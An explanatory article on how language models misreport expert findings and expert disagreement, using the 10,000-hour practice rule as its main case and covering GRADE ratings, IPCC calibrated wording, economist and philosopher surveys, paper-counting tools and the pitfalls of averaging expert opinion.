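# How language models report expert findings and expert disagreement

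## What goes wrong when a model reports expert findings

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People ask them about things that specialists study, such as whether a drug works, how a higher minimum wage affects employment, or how long it takes to get good at the violin. The models learn to produce text from a very large collection of existing text, which includes some of the specialists' own papers but far more news stories, blog posts and textbooks that retell those papers, often wrongly.

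A model can give a fluent answer that no specialist would endorse. Sometimes the error concerns a single result. The *source finding*, meaning what a particular study or specialist concluded, includes a population, an effect size, conditions and a degree of certainty. The *popular version*, the restatement that circulates most widely outside the specialist literature, usually omits these details. In other cases, the answer misstates where the field stands. Specialists may have reached an *expert consensus*, a conclusion that nearly all of them accept, as shown by a named review, survey or assessment. Or they may face a *contested conclusion*, on which qualified people disagree after seeing the same evidence. Psychologists' research on practice and expertise is a useful example because it contains both a badly distorted finding and a real expert dispute.

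### The ten-thousand-hour rule

For *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*, Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer (1993) asked professors at the Music Academy of West Berlin to nominate violin students who might become international soloists. Ten of these took part, along with ten good violin students from the same department and ten from the music education department, which had lower admission standards. Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in every year since taking up the violin, and the researchers used these estimates to calculate total hours. By age 18, the best group had averaged 7,410 hours, the good group 5,301 and the future music teachers 3,420.

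The famous 10,000-hour figure is for a slightly later age, 20. *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014) gives the best group's average at that age as over 10,000 hours, against about 7,800 and 4,600 for the other two groups. All of these averages are based on the students' recollections. When the students also kept a diary for a week, their estimates of a typical week were 5.2 hours too high, although the error did not differ between groups.

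Ericsson and colleagues drew two conclusions about practice, one much stronger than the other. In summarizing the violin study, they wrote only that practice is related to the performance of adult musicians, and they mentioned other possible influences, such as the quality of teachers. In their theoretical discussion, they argued that differences in final performance could "largely be accounted for" by practice, and they doubted that innate talent played any important role. A faithful account of the paper has to include both conclusions.

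Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *Outliers* (2008) turned this into the "10,000-hour rule", which made ten thousand hours the magic number for expertise. Ericsson objected in interviews and in print. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, Ericsson and Harwell (2019) wrote that the research gave no evidence for a magical number, and that around 25,000 hours would be a better estimate for winning an international piano competition. They also complained that Gladwell wrote about practice in general rather than *deliberate practice*, by which they mean individual training designed by a qualified teacher, with a clear goal, immediate feedback and repeated attempts. Gladwell's examples included public performances and paid work.

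The popular version has some basis in Ericsson's own words, though. He told readers of the *Harvard Business Review* that even the most gifted performers need at least ten years, or 10,000 hours, of intense training before they win international competitions. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald quote this line against him in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (2020).

The dispute among specialists concerns a different question, namely how far differences in practice explain why some people perform better than others. In a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, Macnamara et al. combined 88 studies with 11,135 participants. The correlation between accumulated practice and performance averaged 0.35. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one quantity that the other explains, so practice explained about 12% of the variance in performance. The rest reflects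 other causes and errors of measurement. A correction in 2018 moved the figures by a point or two:

| Field | Variance explained, as first published | Variance explained, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| All fields together | 12% | 14% |
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% |

The share also depended on how researchers measured practice. In the original analysis, it was 20% where interviewers asked people to remember their practice and 5% where people kept a log. A second meta-analysis, *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports* (Macnamara et al., 2016), put the share among elite athletes at 1%, although performance correlates weakly with almost anything in a group whose members all perform at nearly the same level.

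Ericsson and Harwell answered with a reanalysis. They dropped every result that failed their criteria for deliberate or purposeful practice and for reproducible performance, and found that practice explained 29% of the variance in the remaining results, or 61% after a correction for unreliable measurement. The correction divides the observed share by the product of the two measures' reliabilities, because noisy measurement makes a real relationship look weaker. The 14% figure is uncorrected, so the comparable figure is 29%, not 61%. If both measures had a reliability of 0.8, the same correction would raise the 14% to about 22%.

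Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Hambrick and colleagues show that in his papers Ericsson sometimes required a teacher to design the practice and sometimes allowed performers to design it themselves. They add that he rejected 87 of the 88 studies in an earlier commentary, including several he had previously cited as support. The two sides also disagree about what result would count against the theory. Hambrick and colleagues take "largely" to mean that practice must explain most of the variance, while Harwell and Southwick, writing in the *Journal of Expertise*, list that reading among the misconceptions about Ericsson's work. The 61% figure probably needs more caution than the other headline figure, because the theory's defenders selected the studies behind it after the larger analysis had gone against them.

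Macnamara and Maitra (2019) repeated the violin study in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, with 39 violinists in Cleveland, and kept both the interviewers and the students unaware of the skill groups. By age 18 the best players had averaged 8,224 hours of practice, the good ones 9,844, and the less accomplished ones 4,558. The difference between the top two groups was not statistically reliable, given the spread. Individual totals in the good group ranged from 3,120 to 21,268 hours, which is hard to reconcile with any single threshold. Practice still separated the weakest group from the others, and the overall effect remained substantial, at roughly half the size of the original.

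### Four errors, and what happens when someone fixes one

The error most people would notice first is *repeating the popular version*. A model might write, "Research by Anders Ericsson shows that mastering a skill takes 10,000 hours of practice." If its developers then train it to correct well-known myths with newer statistics, it might instead write, "The 10,000-hour rule is a myth, and practice accounts for only 14% of success."

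That second sentence is an *overgeneralization* because it states a result more broadly than the source does, in population, time or practical advice. The 14% figure combines fields whose individual figures range from 1% to 24%. It also describes differences between people, not how much one person would gain by practising. Hambrick and colleagues accept that training can improve an individual's performance enormously, and point out that this would hold even if the correlation across individuals were zero.

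The developers might respond by having the model read more of the literature before giving a number. The model could then write, "Estimates vary, but overall practice explains around 40% of expert performance." This is *averaging away*, which replaces several distinct expert positions with one intermediate or most common position, so that the disagreement disappears. Forty per cent is roughly the midpoint between 14 and 61, and neither camp proposes it as an overall estimate. A reader would not learn that the camps disagree about which studies to include.

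A model told to present both sides would restore the disagreement but might put it in the wrong place, as in "Some psychologists believe that experts need training, while others believe that experts are born." This is *false balance*, presenting a settled question as though informed opinion were evenly divided. Both camps hold that expertise requires training, and Hambrick and colleagues call the point uncontroversial. Plenty of published text would still support that sentence. National Geographic (2014) observed that the debate often appears as nature against nurture, with participants painting their opponents as extremists.

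If the developers tell the model to stop hedging on settled matters, it may present a contested matter as settled too, as in "Psychologists now agree that deliberate practice plays only a minor part in expertise." This averages away the disagreement again, this time by treating the most frequently cited position as everyone's. A general instruction to hedge more or less cannot separate the settled parts of this subject from the contested ones, since both often appear in the same paper. Somebody has to record which parts are settled and which are contested before anyone can score a model's answer.

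### Where the answer comes from

Developers build a model in stages, and each stage can introduce these errors. In *pretraining*, a program has the model predict each next word or word fragment in passages from the text collection, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. This procedure rewards good prediction whether or not the predicted sentence is true. If most passages about ten thousand hours follow Gladwell's account, a model that predicts well will tend to follow it too.

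The practice case gives some idea of what the collection contains. Ericsson and Harwell counted more than 10,000 citations of the 1993 paper by 2019, so the specialist discussion is not small. But as Harwell and Southwick remark, many more people have heard of the 10,000-hour rule than of Ericsson. Some of the popular text also credits the rule to the study itself. When Ericsson died, Lebrecht (2020) wrote in *The shrink who claimed practice makes genius* that the 1993 study had claimed that 10,000 hours would make an average teenager an international virtuoso. A model that learns from such a page learns a false statement about a source, with the correct author and date attached. Repetition is probably only part of the reason models so often reproduce the popular version.

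Humans distorted findings in this way long before language models existed, and the distortion can start close to the researchers. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the journal articles behind them and with 668 news stories about the research. They looked for advice that was more direct than the article's, causal claims that were stronger, and conclusions about humans that went beyond what the article drew from animal research. The table gives the main results.

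| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, when the release exaggerated | News stories with it, when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Inference from animals to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The study is observational, so it cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and reporters may independently exaggerate the same findings. Still, the differences are large, and Sumner and colleagues found little sign that exaggerated releases got more coverage. They also used the journal article as their baseline, so they did not count any overstatement in the article itself. The practice-hours story spread through a book rather than a press office. Young (2020) reports in *Researcher Behind ‘10,000-Hour Rule’ Says Good Teaching Matters, Not Just Practice*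 that Ericsson did not learn that *Outliers* cited him until the book came out.

*Post-training* follows pretraining. People write example answers, rate or compare the model's answers, or set up automatic scoring, and the training program shifts the model toward answers that score well. This stage largely determines how confident and how long an answer is, and whether it mentions another view. It can improve accuracy, but only as far as the people or programs scoring the answers can recognize an accurate one. A rater who knows about practice only from *Outliers* may well mark the 10,000-hour answer as correct. A rater told to prefer neutral answers may reward the sentence about born experts and trained ones.

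When a model answers only from what it learned in training, it gives a *closed-book answer*. Many chatbots can also search the web, and users can paste in a paper. The software places these documents before the question, and the model generates its answer from both. This should help in cases like the violinists, since the 1993 paper states its sample and method plainly. The model can still omit these limits on the finding when it summarizes, or the search can return the wrong document, such as Lebrecht's notice.

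A model may report a wrong figure even when it quotes a specialist source accurately. In July 2026, the Association for Psychological Science's abstract page for the 2014 meta-analysis, *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*, still gave the uncorrected figures, eight years after the correction. A model that consulted it would report 26% for games. Specialists make similar mistakes. Ericsson and Harwell give the corrected 14% in their abstract but quote the uncorrected figures for the separate fields in their text. Macnamara and Maitra describe Gladwell's rule as a claim about 10,000 hours of deliberate practice, but according to Ericsson and Harwell, that term never appears in Gladwell's book.

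## Establishing what the experts concluded

To score a model's answer for fidelity, someone first has to write a *reference record*, a statement of what the experts concluded. It can draw on a single paper, a systematic review, an official assessment or a survey of specialists, depending on the question.

For a question about one study, the paper itself is the right source, because it gives the sample, the measurements and the authors' own wording. The practice-hours case suggests keeping the authors' empirical conclusions separate from their theoretical arguments, and taking the numbers from the corrected version. But a single paper cannot establish where the field stands, because its authors may be in a minority and later work may have weakened the result, as the Cleveland repeat of the violin study did.

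### Reviews with graded certainty

A systematic review searches for all the studies on a question by a stated method and assesses them together. Cochrane, which publishes such reviews in health care, requires its authors to rate the certainty of the evidence with a system called GRADE. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) defines certainty as how confident one can be that an estimate is close to the quantity of interest. GRADE has four levels. The description of the top level below paraphrases *Assessing certainty of evidence*, from Australia's medical research council (NHMRC), and the descriptions of the other three paraphrase the Japanese Society for Dialysis Therapy's *Peritoneal Dialysis Guidelines 2019 Part 2*.

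| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High | Very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate |
| Moderate | Moderately confident, but the true effect could be very different |
| Low | Limited confidence; the true effect may be very different |
| Very low | Almost no confidence; the true effect is probably very different |

Evidence from randomized trials starts with a high rating. Evidence from observational studies normally starts with a low rating, because people who choose a treatment may differ from people who don't. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies have serious flaws, if their results differ without explanation, if they address the question only indirectly, if the estimate is imprecise, or if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished. They lower it by one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one. They can also raise it, for example when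 the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

They rate certainty separately for each outcome, which matters for scoring. In one of the handbook's examples, wearing compression stockings on flights of more than six hours cut the risk of a symptomless deep vein clot from about 10 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 among low-risk passengers, with high certainty. The evidence that the stockings also reduced swelling had low certainty, because the studies used an unvalidated scale and did not conceal who wore them. There is no estimate for clots that cause symptoms, since none of the 2,821 participants had one. A model that wrote "strong evidence shows that flight stockings prevent dangerous clots" would attach the high rating to the wrong outcome.

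GRADE rates evidence, not expert opinion. Specialists can all agree that the evidence on a treatment is weak, or disagree about what to recommend even when it is strong. GRADE works best for questions about interventions, so it is less suited to a question such as why some violinists play better than others. The ratings also involve judgement, so Cochrane requires reviewers to justify each one and prefers two people to rate the evidence independently.

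### The IPCC's calibrated wording

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assembles teams of scientists to assess the climate literature as a whole. Its author teams use a fixed vocabulary, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* and which the IPCC kept for its Sixth Assessment Report. The vocabulary has two scales. *Likelihood* expresses a probability:

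| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

*Confidence* has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level after judging how good the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how much the evidence and the experts agree (low, medium or high). Confidence is not a probability, so a model that reports "high confidence" as "a 90% chance" is wrong.

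"Likely" covers probabilities up to 100%, so translating it as "about 70%" is wrong. Authors may not use "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they say so and assign no confidence level. They may state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming, so a missing hedge in a model's answer is not always a fault.

The IPCC uses both scales to report equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It gives a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C, with high confidence. The very likely range runs from 2°C, with high confidence, to 5°C, with only medium confidence. An earlier wording of the chapter gave the same ranges without confidence levels, so a record copied from it would not show that the IPCC has more confidence in the lower bound of the very likely range than in the upper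 one.

This is probably the most useful kind of source for a reference record, because it separates the strength of the evidence from the amount of agreement, but it has weaknesses, and most fields have nothing like it. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of how IPCC authors apply the vocabulary, starts from criticism that they used it inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear. Government delegates also question the wording when the panel adopts its reports. The work is slow and laborious. The IPCC based its latest physical-science assessment on more than 14,000 publications available by January 31, 2021, so a record that relies on it is nearly six years behind.

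### Surveys of specialists

Where no assessment exists, someone can ask the specialists directly. The Clark Center for Global Markets, at the University of Chicago's business school, regularly sends its panels of economists a statement about policy. Each panelist answers on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "uncertain" in the middle, and rates their confidence from one to ten. The center publishes each panelist's name, answer and any comments. According to the center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page, since September 2022 the statements have used only two words for the size of an effect. "Substantial" means large enough to matter for the behaviour in question, and "measurable" means that the direction is clear but experts might disagree about whether the effect is substantial.

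The Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?* (2026) reports the US panel's responses to the statement that AI will substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next ten years. Weighted by confidence, almost two-thirds were uncertain, 9% agreed, 23% disagreed and 2% strongly disagreed. A model that summarized this as "economists are divided" would mislead its reader, because the most common answer was "uncertain". On whether AI will reduce the earning potential of substantial numbers of high-skilled workers, 51% agreed or strongly agreed and 13% disagreed.

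These figures are weighted by confidence, so they are not head counts. Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, analysed the panel's answers to 80 questions up to October 2012 and found that economists with Chicago doctorates rated their confidence about 1.5 points higher than otherwise similar colleagues with Berkeley doctorates. The weighting therefore makes answers from some schools' graduates count more than others. The record should also keep the unweighted shares.

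A report of what experts concluded should also state what counts as disagreement. Gordon and Dahl's main measure counted an answer as disagreement only if it took the side opposite the consensus, and 6% of answers did. By that measure, a question on which 54% disagreed to some degree and 41% were uncertain counted as a consensus, because nobody agreed. When Gordon and Dahl instead counted any answer other than the most common one, treating "uncertain" as a separate answer, the figure was 30%.

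The PhilPapers Survey does something similar for philosophy, on a larger scale. In 2020 its organizers invited 7,685 philosophers to answer up to 100 questions, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. Respondents could accept or lean toward a view, endorse several views, or write in another. On free will, 59% favoured compatibilism, the view that we can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything we do. On the main theories of ethics, 37% favoured virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism. If we count only people who chose a single theory, the figures fall to 25%, 20% and 21%, which puts consequentialism ahead of deontology. The correct answer to a test question about the second most popular theory therefore depends on how we count responses.

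Surveys are the best source for the share of experts who hold each position, but they contain little about the experts' reasons and rarely give an effect size. An economist who agrees that an effect is "substantial" could mean 2% or 20%, so a model can't get the figure from that answer.

### Why counting papers is a poor substitute

Counting the papers on each side of a question takes less effort than surveying experts, but it can mislead. Consensus, an AI search tool for academic papers, does this count automatically for some questions and displays the result as a coloured bar called the "Consensus Meter". *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*, from McGill University's Office for Science and Society, describes tests of the tool from around September 2025. When the tester asked whether ivermectin can treat cancer, the meter showed most of the evidence in favour, although according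 to the written summary there was not enough evidence in humans.

The free mode summarizes at most ten papers, from their abstracts alone, and the quality of each study does not seem to affect the meter. A result in mice can count toward the answer to a question that was almost certainly about people. The choice of papers is also unstable. A question about the "benefits" of cupping brought up different papers, and a much more favorable answer, than one about the "scientific consensus" on it. Three identical questions about acetaminophen in pregnancy produced noticeably different accounts of the risk. These were one writer's informal tests, and the product may have changed since. The tool did well in other respects; for example, the tester found no invented references. But better software would not fix the problem of measuring agreement by counting papers.

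Schünemann and colleagues describe a case where counting studies would mislead even if the count included every published paper. Fourteen studies of flavonoids for haemorrhoids showed apparently large benefits, so a count would show unanimous support. But the studies enrolled only 1,432 patients in total, and sponsors were heavily involved in most of them, which raises the suspicion that unfavourable studies were never published.

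Counting also runs into trouble when a question is settled, because researchers stop arguing for what everyone accepts. The best-known example is the figure of 97% for climate change. Cook and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, had volunteers rate 11,944 abstracts published between 1991 and 2011:

| Position on human-caused warming | Share of all abstracts | Share of abstracts with a position |
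|---|---|---|
| Endorses it | 32.6% | 97.1% |
| States no position | 66.4% | – |
| Rejects it | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Uncertain about the cause | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The 97.1% is the share of abstracts endorsing human-caused warming among those that took a position, so it leaves out the two-thirds that took none. The popular version, "97% of scientists agree", turns this into a claim about scientists. The paper reports separately that 98.4% of the authors whose abstracts took a position endorsed human-caused warming, but nearly two-thirds of all the authors had abstracts that took none. The endorsements also include abstracts that only implied a human cause, such as one that treats storing carbon in soil as a way of limiting climate change. Many of the endorsing abstracts did not say that humans cause most of the warming.

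Reporting that only a third of climate papers support the consensus would be a worse error than applying the 97.1% figure to scientists. Cook and colleagues also asked authors to rate their own papers in full. Of the papers whose abstracts took no position, 53.8% endorsed human-caused warming according to their authors. Among all self-rated papers that took a position, 97.2% endorsed it. Only 14% of the authors contacted replied, and the volunteers who rated the abstracts accepted the consensus themselves, which the paper acknowledges as a possible source of bias. Critics have attacked the sample and the ratings, and the team has published a rebuttal. The consensus does not depend on this one study. Cook and colleagues cite earlier surveys that found 97–98% agreement among publishing climate experts, which is close to the popular claim. A good record would cite those surveys for the claim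 about scientists and use the 97.1% figure only for abstracts.

### Extracting the state of opinion with a language model

A language model can read far more papers than a team of volunteers, and it can record degrees of support instead of a yes or no. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, tried this approach on research into high-temperature superconductivity. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance. In conventional ones, vibrations of the crystal bind electrons into pairs, but this cannot explain the materials that superconduct at unusually high temperatures. Physicists have argued about the mechanism in those materials since the 1980s.

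The team found 179,538 publications on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most cited tenth from each year, about 17,900 papers. Software grouped the abstracts into topics, which specialists refined into nine candidate mechanisms. The team then showed GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, 25 examples that specialists had prepared, and had it score each paper's support for each mechanism from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully supportive). Of these papers, 5,446 supported at least one mechanism, and those supported 1.79 mechanisms on average.

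Three mechanisms received most of the support: antiferromagnetic fluctuations, crystal vibrations (the conventional explanation), and strong interactions among electrons. Support differed between families of materials and changed over time, with the conventional explanation losing its early dominance after physicists discovered copper-based superconductors in the late 1980s. Papers on copper-based materials outnumber the rest, so shares of support across the whole field would mostly describe that family. A record of this subject should therefore have a separate entry for each family.

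To check the method, Cheng and colleagues took 50 random papers and varied the wording of the prompt, the wording of the abstracts, the randomness of the output and the model. The ranking of mechanisms barely changed, although switching models made the most difference. This is good evidence that the scores are stable but weaker evidence that they are right, because all the models came from one company and could misread a paper in the same way.

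The weighting is a bigger worry. In one analysis the team multiplied each score by the paper's citations and by a factor that favours newer techniques. With the value they chose, a technique from 2016 counts more than seven times as much as one from 1976. After this adjustment, even support for the conventional explanation of superconductivity in pure elements fell. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the weighting may reveal emerging reinterpretations, but the weighting itself may have produced the shift. They acknowledge that the method does not fully separate findings from interpretations, or supportive citations from critical ones. Its output is best treated as a map of the positions in a literature, for specialists to correct. The shares are of papers, so it would be wrong to report them as shares of physicists.

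### A usable record

A workable record needs seven fields: the claim, the population, the effect, the certainty, the positions experts hold and the share holding each, the date, and who counts as an expert. Most of these come almost directly from Cochrane's summary tables, which list the population, the size of each effect, the number of participants and the certainty. The positions and the definition of an expert come from survey practice. The practice-hours case needs more than one record because "What did the 1993 study find?" and "How much does practice matter?" have different answers.

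| Field | The 1993 violin study | The dispute over practice |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Better groups had practised more; the authors also argue that practice largely accounts for differences in final performance | Contested: how much of the difference in performance between people practice explains |
| Population | 30 violin students at one academy in West Berlin | 11,135 participants in 88 studies across five fields; the rival reanalysis uses a selection of the results |
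| Effect | Average hours by age 18: 7,410, 5,301 and 3,420 | 14% of variance overall, from 1% to 24% by field; in the reanalysis 29%, or 61% after correcting for unreliable measurement |
| Certainty | Low: small, observational, hours from memory; a 2019 repeat found about half the effect | Low at best: observational, with results that vary by field and by how researchers measured practice |
| Positions and shares | The authors' own; shares do not apply | Practice matters but leaves most of the variance unexplained (Hambrick, Macnamara, Oswald); properly defined deliberate practice explains much more (Ericsson, Harwell). Shares unknown |
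| Date | 1993, with the repeat from 2019 | Literature to 2020, including the 2018 correction |
| Who counts as an expert | The study's authors | Researchers with peer-reviewed work on practice and skilled performance |

The certainty entries apply GRADE's reasoning informally and are not official ratings. "Shares unknown" is a valid entry, and replacing it with an even split would invent a finding. A third, shorter record should cover the settled point, that expertise requires extensive training, and note that it is considered settled because the two camps agree, not because of a survey. A scorer can use these records to reject both the "around 40%" answer and the "born or trained" one.

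### Whose opinion, and when

Expert panels can be unrepresentative. Chicago Booth's *Clark Center Panels* describes the panelists as senior faculty at the most elite research universities in the United States and Europe. The PhilPapers Survey covers mainly philosophers who publish in English, and its questions come from Western, mostly analytic traditions. Gordon and Dahl found no rival camps among the Clark Center's economists. Panelists from the same department or doctoral programme were no more likely to agree with each other than with other panelists. Panelists were also much less likely to be uncertain, or to reject the majority view, on questions that Gordon and Dahl themselves judged to have a large academic literature. These findings are evidence against the suspicion that the answers merely reflect school loyalties, but they cannot show that economists elsewhere would answer the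 same way.

The practical remedy is to name the group and, where possible, report several groups separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* does this for a survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, of 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and AI policy, 38 forecasters with strong track records, and 401 members of the public. The economists and AI specialists had broadly similar expectations, according to the Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, so the choice between those two groups made little difference.

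That headline raises the other objection, that expert opinion changes. It does, but reports can also exaggerate how much. The same article reports that most of the economists expect growth only a little faster than before, and consider the drastic scenario unlikely but plausible. Opinion can also appear to change because surveys asked different people. The first PhilPapers Survey, in 2009, covered 99 departments, and the second covered a much broader population, so the organizers warn against comparing the main results. They measured change using a separate group of 100 similar departments.

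A record therefore needs a date and a schedule for rechecking it. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts' estimates can stay anchored to earlier values for longer than the evidence justifies, and the same can happen to whoever maintains the record. If a model with web access contradicts an entry dated January 2021, the scorer should check the model's source before marking the answer wrong.

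## Deciding how an answer should present agreement and disagreement

Even with a good reference record, the developer has to choose which parts an answer should include, because most people who ask a chatbot a question want a few sentences. The developer also has to decide when the answer should state a conclusion outright rather than describe a dispute.

It makes sense to decide claim by claim, because one question often mixes settled and contested matters. Whether 10,000 hours of practice makes an expert, for example, is partly a question about the need for training, which is settled, and partly about how much practice explains, which is not. After splitting the question, the developer can look up each claim in the record and apply these rules:

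| What the record contains | What the answer should do |
|---|---|
| A conclusion that nearly all specialists accept | State it as a fact, with its limits |
| Distinct positions with known shares | Give each position, its share and its main reason |
| Distinct positions with unknown shares | Give the positions and reasons, and add that the shares are unknown |
| Estimates of one quantity that cluster around one value | Give a pooled figure with a range |
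| Mostly "uncertain" responses, or very weak evidence | Say that the experts do not know |
| One study, one person's theory, or a figure that depends on one team's choices | Name the person or team |

A settled conclusion usually needs no attribution. "According to NASA, human activity is warming the planet" is true, but it makes a conclusion that nearly all climate scientists accept sound like one agency's opinion. If the user doubts the conclusion, the answer should add how many experts accept it. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022) pooled 43 experiments on this kind of message. Telling people about the consensus on climate change, genetically modified food or vaccines raised their estimates of expert agreement by about half a standard deviation, but raised their own belief in the facts by only about an eighth of a standard deviation.

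Someone also has to choose how much agreement counts as "nearly all". Ninety per cent of specialists is a reasonable but arbitrary cutoff, and a finding that 88% accept shouldn't get a completely different answer from one that 92% accept. Giving the percentage whenever it is near the cutoff solves most of this problem.

Naming researchers is useful when a claim depends on who made it. An answer that gives the 61% figure for practice without naming Ericsson and Harwell presents one team's analysis as a fact about practice. Ericsson's doubts about innate talent are part of his theory, so it is also useful to attribute them to him.

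### The case for one pooled figure

Averaging experts' estimates has a good record. *Combining Forecasts* (Armstrong, 2001) reviewed 30 comparisons and found that combined forecasts had errors about 12.5% smaller than those of the typical individual forecast. Simple averages are also hard to improve on. *Combining Expert Forecasts* (Genre et al., 2013) tested more elaborate methods on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Few beat the simple average for economic growth and unemployment, although some did better for inflation.

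Part of the reason is arithmetic. For any set of estimates,

(mean − truth)² = average of (estimate − truth)² − average of (estimate − mean)²

The last term can't be negative, so the squared error of the mean forecast is never larger than the experts' average squared error. Suppose two economists forecast inflation of 2% and 7%, and it turns out to be 5%. Their squared errors are 9 and 4, which average 6.5. The mean forecast is 4.5%, with a squared error of 0.25. The gap between the experts' average squared error and that of the mean forecast grows as the experts disagree more.

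This guarantee is relative to the average expert, so the best expert can still be more accurate than the mean. If the forecasts had been 7% and 9%, for example, the better one would have been closer to the truth than their mean of 8%. Averaging works well when experts err in different directions, but it cannot remove an error they all share.

Still, a reader often needs one number. Someone drawing up next year's household budget has little use for forty separate inflation forecasts, so the answer should give a pooled figure with a range. Medicine relies on pooling too; without it, a model would have to list every trial of flight stockings separately. A pooled figure is fine when the experts estimate the same quantity, defined in the same way, and their estimates form a single cluster. The 14% and the 61% for practice should not be pooled because they measure different quantities.

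A plain average of probabilities can also be too cautious. Suppose two doctors start from even odds that a patient has a disease, then each sees a different test result and arrives at 70%. If the tests are independent, the combined odds are 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84%. Averaging gives only 70% because it doesn't account for the doctors having separate evidence. If both had seen the same test result, 70% would be right. A model therefore has to take the experts' reasons into account, even when the user only wants a number.

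### What averaging loses

Someone who has to make a single decision does not always need to average the experts' estimates. Suppose a town has to build a sea wall. Half the experts it consults expect the sea to rise by 0.5 metres, and half expect 1.5 metres. The wall costs $10 million per half-metre of height, and a flood would cost $100 million.

| Height of wall | Cost of wall | Expected flood damage | Total |
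|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | $10 million | $50 million | $60 million |
| 1.0 m | $20 million | $50 million | $70 million |
| 1.5 m | $30 million | $0 | $30 million |

Building for the average forecast, one metre, is the worst of the three choices. The town would pay for a higher wall and still flood if the more pessimistic experts were right. A model that reported only "about one metre" would leave out the experts' disagreement, which the town most needed to know about.

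Averages cause more problems when a user combines several of them. Suppose a new kind of power plant depends on two untested parts. Half the engineers give each part a 90% chance of working, and the other half give each 10%. Every engineer treats the parts as independent, so each multiplies the two probabilities to get the chance that both work.

| | First part works | Second part works | Both work |
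|---|---|---|---|
| Optimists | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Pessimists | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 41% |

If a user asks a model about each part separately and gets the average forecast of 0.5 both times, they will multiply the two and conclude that the plant has a 25% chance. Averaging the engineers' joint forecasts gives 41%. The two results differ because the same engineers are optimistic about both parts. In general, the average of the products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance of the experts' two probabilities, which here is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

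Anyone who thinks one camp is right but has no idea which should use 41%, even though no engineer gives that estimate. Each puts the chance at 81% or 1%. The pooled figures also imply that if the first part works, the second has an 82% chance of working (0.41 divided by 0.5), although every engineer regards the parts as unrelated. This inference makes sense for an outsider, because the first part working is evidence that the optimists are right, but it would be wrong to report it as the engineers' conclusion.

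Majority voting has a similar problem, the *discursive dilemma*, which List and Pettit (2002) analysed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Suppose three experts agree that doctors should prescribe a drug only if it works and its side effects are tolerable.

| | The drug works | Its side effects are tolerable | Doctors should prescribe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert B | Yes | No | No |
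| Expert C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each expert is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit proved that no rule, including majority voting, can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments on linked claims like these if it accepts any consistent combination of individual views, treats the experts equally, and decides every claim in the same way from the votes on that claim alone.

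A model that learns to give the most common expert answer to each question can become inconsistent in the same way, and checking its answers one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem. The panel could vote only on the two conditions and derive the recommendation from them, but it would then recommend a drug that two of its three members wouldn't prescribe. It could instead vote only on the recommendation, but that would leave out the reasons. A model can answer without taking a majority view at all, by reporting that one expert would prescribe the drug, another objects to the side effects, and the third doubts that it works.

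### False balance and its effect on readers

False balance comes from a respectable journalistic norm of giving both sides of a dispute roughly equal attention. In *Balance as Bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined how the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. Of the articles they classified, 53% gave human and natural causes roughly equal attention, 35% mentioned both but emphasized the human contribution, about 6% presented only the human contribution, and about 6% emphasized doubts about the human contribution.

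The 53% figure also needs its date, because Boykoff's follow-up, *Flogging a Dead Norm?* (2007), found that American newspapers had largely stopped doing this by 2005 and 2006. Models presumably still learn from the older articles.

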